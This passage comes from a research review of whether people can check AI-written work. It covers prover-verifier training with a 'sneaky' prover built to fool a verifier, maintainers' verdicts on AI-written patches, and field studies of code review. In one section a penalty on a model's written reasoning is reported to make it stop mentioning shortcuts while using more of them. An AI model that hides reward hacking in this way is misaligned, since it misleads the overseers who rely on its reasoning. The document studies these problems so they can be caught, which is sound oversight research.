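Their method builds on the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The prover is a model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The aim is a pair of models with two properties:

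- Completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts the solution.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it.

A perfect verifier accepts all correct outputs (*a* = 1) and no wrong ones (*m* = 0), but real models can only approach this.

The prover plays two roles, and its instructions specify which one. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that convince it. Training alternates between two steps:

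1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions with known answers to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. They hold the verifier fixed and train the prover in both roles, using a different set of problems.

The researchers then replace part of the verifier's training data with solutions the newly trained prover wrote in both roles, half of them right and half wrong. They start the next round with fresh copies of both models, so only the verifier's data carry over.

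The prover's reward depends on how the verifier's score compares with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The examples below show the reward for a solution that scores 0.8 above this average and for one that scores below it.

| Verifier's score | Prover's role | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 above average | Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
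| 0.8 above average | Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Below average | Either | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore receives a penalty when its correct solution fails to convince the verifier. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which prover had written a solution without checking whether it was right. Human reviewers could make a similar mistake if they learned to trust a style that usually goes with good work.

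Kirchner and colleagues also analyse an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. They prove that this game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The main idea of the proof is that if the verifier gave any wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution. The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution, and there is no guarantee that training real neural networks will reach the equilibrium. People differ even more from the ideal, since they may misjudge a check even when told exactly what to check, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

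The sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the initial model's, and far more of them were correct. No human took part in the training, so making solutions easier for a small model to check seems to have made them easier for people to check too.

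The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People became less accurate at judging its solutions in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results.

The method also depended on the verifier's size, and worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have fixed both problems.

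### The legibility tax and the translator

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%, a difference of about 20 percentage points. A developer who competes on benchmark scores would be reluctant to accept that loss.

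Kirchner and colleagues suspected that some of this loss was avoidable, because they had used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite its working in a checkable form.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver only for correctness, then leave it unchanged while they train a faithful translator to rewrite its work. The translator must keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. A sneaky translator tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The faithful translator loses reward for making the solver's wrong answers especially convincing, so it has no incentive to cover up the solver's mistakes.

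| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it recovered almost all the accuracy that the ordinary game lost. But the comparison probably overstates that loss. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game lost about three fifths of the solver's accuracy, while the original lost about a quarter. They used much smaller models, changed several details of the training and stopped it after four rounds. They also acknowledge that their prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could be another main reason for its low score.

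It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They observe that the translations became shorter and more structured, but an example in their paper shows that such solutions can still be hard to check. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The correct answer is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution shows 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader who checks only the written steps would find no error in either solution, and the wrong answer follows more naturally from the last step.

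### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Not training the solver's reasoning to look good may have another advantage. Kirchner and colleagues worried that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related effect in a small experimental training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

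During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures describe the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, and not training in general, made the model mention shortcuts less often. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have thought that the model was improving.

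### How far the results carry over

The time limits are a reason for caution. Evaluators had three minutes per answer, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. With an hour per answer, they would surely have caught more errors. But the limits were the same for answers from before and after the model's training, so they alone can't explain why people's judgments got worse. Short checks are also realistic. Wen and colleagues note that people who rate answers for public leaderboards may spend only a minute on each, and code reviewers face growing queues. Nobody has tested whether more time would close the gap between the error rates before and after training or only lower both.

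Expert judges might also be harder to mislead. The students who judged programs knew Python but were not professional reviewers, and Wen and colleagues did not compare people with different levels of skill. Lack of expertise explains the maths results less convincingly, because most adults can check grade-school arithmetic. Those judges probably struggled because the solutions were long and confusing.

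It is harder to say how the results apply to stronger models. A stronger model may be better at persuading people, but it also depends less on persuasion, because it can more often earn the reward by being right. The experiment by Chandna and colleagues supports this, since their model learned to answer correctly once it had the information to do so. The risk is probably greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model and where the reward doesn't reliably measure whether answers are correct. For current models, those tasks are much harder than the ones in these experiments, and would also be harder for people to check.

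The maths experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can become more capable without its work becoming harder to check. Two copies of the same model both became more accurate during training, but one copy's solutions became harder for people to judge while the other's became easier. How easily people can check a model's work therefore depends partly on what its developers reward. If they reward only passing tests or correct final answers, they are not training the model to produce work that people can easily check.

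Rewarding legibility is not yet a general solution, because both versions of the prover-verifier game need training problems with known answers, and many of the outputs that are hardest to verify respond to problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers will also write them for other problems, but they trained on a single set of maths problems and did not test this.

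## Maintainers' verdicts on patches from successive models

A patch must not only pass tests but also satisfy the project's maintainers, who care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other code working. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the study also gives some evidence on whether maintainers' acceptance rates rise as quickly as test scores.

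### How METR collected the verdicts

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests check that the patch solves the problem, and others that it doesn't break anything else.

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, much as they would in their own projects, but METR did not tell them where any patch came from. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a reason. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks because the patches applied to old versions of the code. METR told them that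 the patches had passed tests, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents hadn't been told to write any.

To find out how consistent these verdicts were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. Differences in taste probably explain much of the disagreement, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

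### The size of the gap

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. After adjustment for maintainers' own inconsistency, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

METR also published the gap without the adjustment, which was 34.9 points. Together, the two versions imply the following figures.

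| | Average across the five models | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 58% | 28 points |
| Patches that maintainers accepted | 23% | 13 points |
| The same, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% | 18 points |

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR treated the 68% baseline as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the rate were 55% and 30 points if it were 81%. The gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR had only one maintainer for pytest, so that figure may partly reflect one strict reviewer.

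### Whether the gap is widening

The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate (standard error 5.5), which METR calls only weak evidence. When METR kept only the models that had the best test scores at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The gap widened by more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest, but the estimate for scikit-learn showed it narrowing.

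Even if the gap did widen, the overall trend is not evidence that patches that passed the tests became less likely to satisfy a maintainer as models improved. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 58% of the test pass rate. If that proportion had stayed constant while the pass rate rose by 28 points a year, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year and the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR found.

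Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data, that models' programming had not improved for over a year. It compared three ways of describing the acceptance rates by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the others. A constant rate had the lowest squared error (0.0100), followed by a single step up around the end of 2024 (0.0117) and a steadily rising line (0.0129).

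Five data points are too few to support this. The square roots of those errors are about 10, 11 and 11 percentage points, so the three descriptions predict almost equally well. The author also chose the step after looking at the chart. When *Are LLMs not getting better?* was posted to the forum LessWrong, commenters added that METR had mixed flagship and mid-sized models and had tested nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The re-analysis is still a useful warning that METR's data are compatible with anything from rapid improvement to very little.

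METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests but only 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks such gaps close fast because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take between 8 and 16 months. But this assumes that the horizon judged by maintainers grows as quickly as overall capabilities, and METR's estimates of its growth are too noisy to show whether it does.

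### Why maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The most serious was core functionality failure, meaning the patch did not correctly fix the issue. Other patches fixed the issue but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons changed between releases without a consistent direction:

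- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among them.
- From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share that maintainers accepted barely rose. Many tasks moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor quality.
- From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality.

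GPT-5 came out between the last two of these models and passed about as many tests as they did, but its code quality was substantially worse, which test scores alone would not have shown.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet best supports the worry that better models make review harder. A reviewer who relied on passing tests would have accepted more patches that didn't do what they were meant to do. But the next two releases did not continue this pattern, so it looks more like a feature of one model than a result of growing capability.

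### What the verdicts leave out

METR counted the patches that maintainers rejected, so a patch counted as accepted if the maintainer overlooked a bug in it. A model whose bugs were harder to spot would therefore have scored higher. Some of the accepted patches were probably wrong, since reviewers in experiments often miss faults. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took, which could show whether newer models' patches take more work to judge, but METR's write-up doesn't compare these times across models.

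The agents had no chance to revise their work either. Human contributors usually get comments and try again, and many of the 47 human patches had presumably been revised this way. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. The patches were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, which a maintainer can read closely, so the study provides little evidence about large changes.

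### Faults in the tests themselves

Tests and experts sometimes disagree because the tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them. At least six engineers reviewed each of these 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

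The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

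These flaws make tests reject good code, whereas METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests. The flaws also cast some doubt on METR's decision to count every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. METR checked this by showing maintainers 31 failed patches, from 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. OpenAI's higher figure doesn't contradict this, because a flawed test can also fail wrong patches, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that models often failed. But 27 tasks is a small sample, and if the tests did reject many good patches, METR's gap is somewhat too large.

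OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Maintainers should also accept a patch that matches the original fix, so memorised answers probably make METR's gap look smaller.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%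 in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% pass rate came from broken tasks.

OpenAI remarks that flaws in evaluations have become easier to find because stronger models can inspect tests and patches in more depth than was practical for people. In this respect, greater capability makes verification easier. But the agents tended to miss tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete fixes pass, so they are the flaws most likely to lead to wrong acceptances. The engineers may have undercounted them too, since they saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

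### Benchmarks that score quality

Several newer benchmarks try to measure what maintainers want as well as whether the code works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so competes with some of the companies whose models it tests. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and otherwise its score depends on how many criteria it meets. Tests and other automatic checks cover some criteria, while a language model judges others, such as readability.

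One task is to write a function for printing warnings throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes where the function prints, these warnings will be split between two places. The patch therefore fails a blocking requirement and scores zero. That seems harsh for a fault with no immediate effect, but ordinary tests can't detect this sort of fault.

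Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, and added 43% more blockers. It put more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Weaker models fell further, with Gemini 4 Argon dropping from 47.5% to 26.3%. Even the strongest models often left faults that a maintainer would object to.

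Quality scores can also rise more slowly than test scores. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's model gained 35 points over its predecessor on DeepSWE, which grades only behaviour, but 8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, which grades quality. The benchmarks have different tasks and scoring rules, so the gap between the gains may have little to do with quality.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* avoids this problem by giving the same patches two scores. The basic score counts patches that pass all the functional tests. The stricter score, called "tasteful", also requires them to avoid bloat, follow the project's practices and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. The last column below divides the stricter score by the basic one.

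| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of working patches that are tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

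In both series, the share of working patches that also met the quality standard rose from about 40% to over 60%. This is some evidence against the idea that quality falls behind as models improve. But the two scores sometimes changed very differently from one release to the next. Opus 4.8 passed slightly fewer tests than Opus 4.7 but wrote far more patches that met the quality standard, while Opus 5 gained 18 points on the tests and only 4 on the stricter score. Opus 5 also wrote more than twice as much code as Opus 4.8 in Sonar's evaluation, so the check for bloat may have lowered its stricter score.

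However, two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge taste. Snorkel AI calibrated their thresholds against human reviewers, but a fault that both models overlook will not lower the score. The results also depend heavily on how the benchmark is run. Ehrenberg's *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a tasteful score of 15.9% in early July. Three weeks later, Ehrenberg's *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (2026) gave the same model 29.5%, after changes to the number of runs, the set of tasks and the judging. The new panel of judges was slightly stricter than the single judge it replaced, so the rise must have come from something else. This 14-point rise for the same model is larger than most of the differences between successive releases in the table.

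## Review of AI-written code in practice: project records and surveys

METR's maintainers judged patches that nobody was going to merge. GitHub records show how people review AI-written code when they intend to use it, and surveys show what developers think of the experience. Both cover far more code than the experiments did. But nobody planted faults in this code or searched all of it for bugs afterwards, so neither can measure the wrong-acceptance rate, *m*.

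### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines how open-source projects changed after developers started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, searched GitHub for Cursor's configuration files and found them in 806 established projects. They dated adoption from the first appearance of such a file, usually between August 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity.

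They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change among similar projects over the same months. If warnings rose by 50 among adopters and by 10 among the similar projects, the estimated effect would be 40. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. Nobody can test that directly, but the groups' trends did not differ significantly before adoption.

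The table shows the average effects after adoption. The researchers used SonarQube to count warnings and to calculate each project's total cognitive complexity.

| Measure | Average effect | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | 4.4 |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | 13.7 |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | 6.7 |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | 4.8 |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 |

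The gain in speed was brief. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted. (The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which doesn't match its own results.)

A second analysis tracked how size, speed and quality affected each other from month to month. With project size held constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9%. So the projects seem to have gained warnings mainly because they had more code. Similarly, in Sonar's tests, the total complexity of the models' solutions rose mainly with their length.

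Complexity also seemed to slow later work. The model's coefficients imply that a project whose complexity doubles adds about 39% fewer lines in the next month. (The paper gives 64.5%, but that is the increase in lines added when complexity halves.) He et al. doubt that this fully explains why the gain in speed vanished, because complexity would have had to roughly quadruple to cancel that gain. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

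The study contains little information about review itself. The median project had three contributors and 18 pull requests in its whole history, so many of these projects probably had nobody else to read the new code. Static analysis warnings aren't confirmed bugs, but He and colleagues use them to estimate how much work it would take to review a project's potential problems. By that measure, the work grew by almost a third.

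### Who reviews agents' pull requests

In a later study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2026) looked at review directly. They sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, and collected the full histories of the 2,860 they could still find. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that these projects merged had no recorded human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which had stayed at about 14%.

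Projects also seemed to choose which of the agents' changes to check. Among projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Between 8% and 14% of people's changes went unreviewed for every type of change.

More of the agents' work now gets reviewed, but often by the person who requested the work. The table covers the whole period and counts every project equally.

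| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on who counts as its author. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is reviewing their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%.

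For catching bugs, review by the developer who assigned the task probably falls somewhere between self-review and independent review. The developer didn't write the code and may well notice the agent's mistakes, but a developer who misunderstood the task will probably check the code against the same misunderstanding. GitHub's rule that the assigning developer's approval doesn't count is a sensible protection against this.

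The average share of agents' pull requests that nobody reviewed, 34.5%, is nearly three times the February 2026 figure because it includes the early months, when most agents' work went unreviewed, and gives small and large projects equal weight. In the median project, nearly every merged pull request had a review in every month, so a minority of projects account for most of the unreviewed merges. The results also look better when unreviewed pull requests are excluded, with no developer the sole reviewer of their own agent's work in about half of the monthly records for individual projects.

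### Whether reviewers become less careful

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion using data from January to July 2025. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into ten equal groups.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
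|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. In the same projects, approvals of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The typical agent pull request had not become smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers start to approve by reflex after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely, so they would not comment less.

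That argument is weak because better code, which has fewer problems to find, would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals. A rational reviewer should also spend less time on work that is usually good, as in Lijo's model of a worker checking drafts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, and that all four agents they compared received updates during the period.

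The finding about experience is harder to attribute to better models, because new and experienced reviewers get each update on the same day. But experience may also teach people which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. Reviewers who learned this would see better code even if they were just as careful as before.

Agarwal and colleagues present their result as the opposite of this one, though both could be right. They measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how people who did review behaved. A project could start requiring review of every agent's change and still get quicker, more lenient reviews. The two study periods also overlap by only about three months. Both studies sorted pull requests by product, such as Copilot or Devin, not by the model behind it. Because models, tools and habits were all changing at once, neither study can show whether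 reviewers treat a stronger model's work differently.

### What a quick merge means

In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median time to merge a pull request in May 2025 was about 20 minutes for an agent's and about 5 hours for a person's. By early 2026, these times had risen to 2–3 hours and about 8 hours. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Agents' changes may have been easier to check, or reviewers may have checked them less thoroughly.

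Some checking may also happen before the project record begins. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that developers merged 28.3% of 33,707 pull requests from AI agents within a minute. They attribute this to agents' success at narrow tasks. But the rate was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex and below 3% for Claude, Devin and Copilot. By these figures, Codex wrote about 98% of the pull requests merged that quickly, so differences between the products probably explain more of the quick merging than the tasks do.

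Nobody can properly review a change in under a minute, so the people using Codex must have either skipped the review or read the code beforehand. Reading it beforehand is plausible in many cases, because Codex lets users inspect its work before they turn it into a pull request, while Copilot opens the pull request itself.

Merge rates have the same problem. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests from AI agents in 489 Python projects. The projects merged 90% of the pull requests from Codex but only 38% of those from Devin. If people discard Codex's failures before opening a pull request, its merge rate omits those failures and makes Codex look more reliable than it is.

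Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that they mostly chose repetitive, well-structured ones. Merge rates were high for work such as documentation and updates to dependencies (the outside code a project relies on), and lower or less stable for work that required a broad understanding of the project. A comparison of all agents' pull requests with all people's is therefore partly a comparison of easy tasks with hard ones.

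### Bugs found after merging

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also came closest to counting the bugs that reviewers missed. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, taken from the same projects and periods. They searched for later commits whose messages contained words such as "bug" or "fix", then traced the repaired lines back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. In each of four successive periods, agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to have introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was negligible.

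This is reassuring for projects that merge agents' work, but it doesn't show that agents' bugs are as easy to spot as people's. The researchers estimated the share of accepted work that is wrong, which depends on how often the work was correct before review (*c*) as well as on *m*. If agents had easier tasks and made fewer mistakes, reviewers could have missed a larger share of those mistakes without changing the result.

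The method also finds only bugs that someone has noticed and fixed. The share of agents' pull requests that introduced a bug fell over time, which the researchers think could reflect better models or more experienced reviewers. But they stopped collecting data in November 2025, so people had less time to find bugs in the later changes.

### Duplicated code

Some faults are hard to see because finding them requires looking at code outside the change. An agent's new function can look fine and pass its tests even if it duplicates an existing one. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents added more redundant code than people did, yet reviewers reacted to agents' pull requests with more neutral or positive emotions. The paper suggests that reviewers check whether the code works but not whether the project already has something like it.

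The evidence for this is narrow. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) notes that the redundancy finding comes from a single Python project. In the Cursor study, the share of duplicated lines did not rise significantly across 806 projects. But SonarQube counts only long, nearly identical blocks, so it would miss a function that does the same job with different code. Polite comments are also poor evidence that reviewers missed something, since reviewers have little reason to express anger at an agent.

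Farrag measured how often reviewers point to existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent had documented a function, and a reviewer recommended mentioning another function from a file the agent had not touched. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% pointed to such code. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. Comments on people's pull requests followed a similar pattern, with no robust difference. If agents do duplicate more code than people do, equal rates of these comments would mean that reviewers are missing more of the duplicates, but Farrag did not measure duplication.

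### Predicting which changes will take the most work

A maintainer with a long queue would benefit from knowing which pull requests will need the most attention. Dao and colleagues trained a model to identify the 20% of agents' pull requests that attracted the most reviews and comments, using only information available when each pull request was opened. The scores below give the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen one from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

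| Tested on | All features | Size of the change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Projects not used in training | 0.83 | 0.65 |

On later pull requests, size alone predicted high effort almost as well as the full model did, and the same was true of many defect predictors in the 1990s. The other features, such as the types of file changed, helped more in unfamiliar projects. A maintainer who examined only the top 20% of pull requests, as ranked by the model, would find 69% of the high-effort ones.

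Predicting the exact amount of effort is harder. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) explained only 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in the time to merge. They report more success at predicting acceptance, but their score of 0.958 out of 1 was only slightly above the 0.957 of a model that always predicted acceptance, because projects merged about 92% of the pull requests in the data.

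Both studies used comments to measure effort, which is a serious drawback because reviewers don't comment on bugs they don't notice. The pull requests with the best-hidden bugs might therefore count as the easiest to review.

### Projects where AI also reviews

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects as the kinds of reviewer changed, regardless of who had written the code. They divided the projects' history into three eras, which began with the first human reviews in the data, the first review by a language model and the first review by an AI agent, respectively.

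The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines between the first and third eras in the 46% of projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in the 32% that moved quickly to AI agents. It did not change significantly in the remaining 22%, which had already used language models in nearly all reviews during the second era.

Dividing by the size of the change makes these figures hard to interpret. A 100-line change decided in one day counts as ten days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change decided in four days counts as four. Reviews can therefore appear faster just because changes have grown, and Zhong and colleagues found that teams often used agent reviewers on larger changes.

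They also looked for six warning signs of poor review, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests with only human reviewers, and in 78% to 94% of those where AI took part. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs one AI reviewer on every pull request will show this sign automatically, so the result isn't good evidence that more bugs got through.

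More worryingly, some of the people did little. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases and a person then replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but that the fix looked very reasonable, and the project merged it.

### From pull requests to releases

If review can't keep up with the volume of code, the gains from AI should shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern. According to Quartz (2026), code-completion tools raised the amount of code submitted for review by about 40%, and adding conversational assistants brought the increase to 140%. Only part of these gains reached releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

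The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A value of zero would mean that they can't replace each other at all. In the standard formula, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* both start at 1 and *H* stays fixed, doubling *A* raises output by 21%, while increasing it tenfold raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but the pattern holds for other weights. Review is one reason human effort might limit output, but Demirer and colleagues' estimate does not separate its effect from those of testing, integration and decisions about what to release.

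Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. According to Jellyfish's account of a preliminary version of their paper, coding became faster with no apparent loss of quality, but business results had not yet improved as much. This seems to conflict with the lasting rise in warnings that He and colleagues found after projects adopted Cursor. One possible reason, which they raise themselves, is that companies often require reviews and tests that small open-source projects lack.

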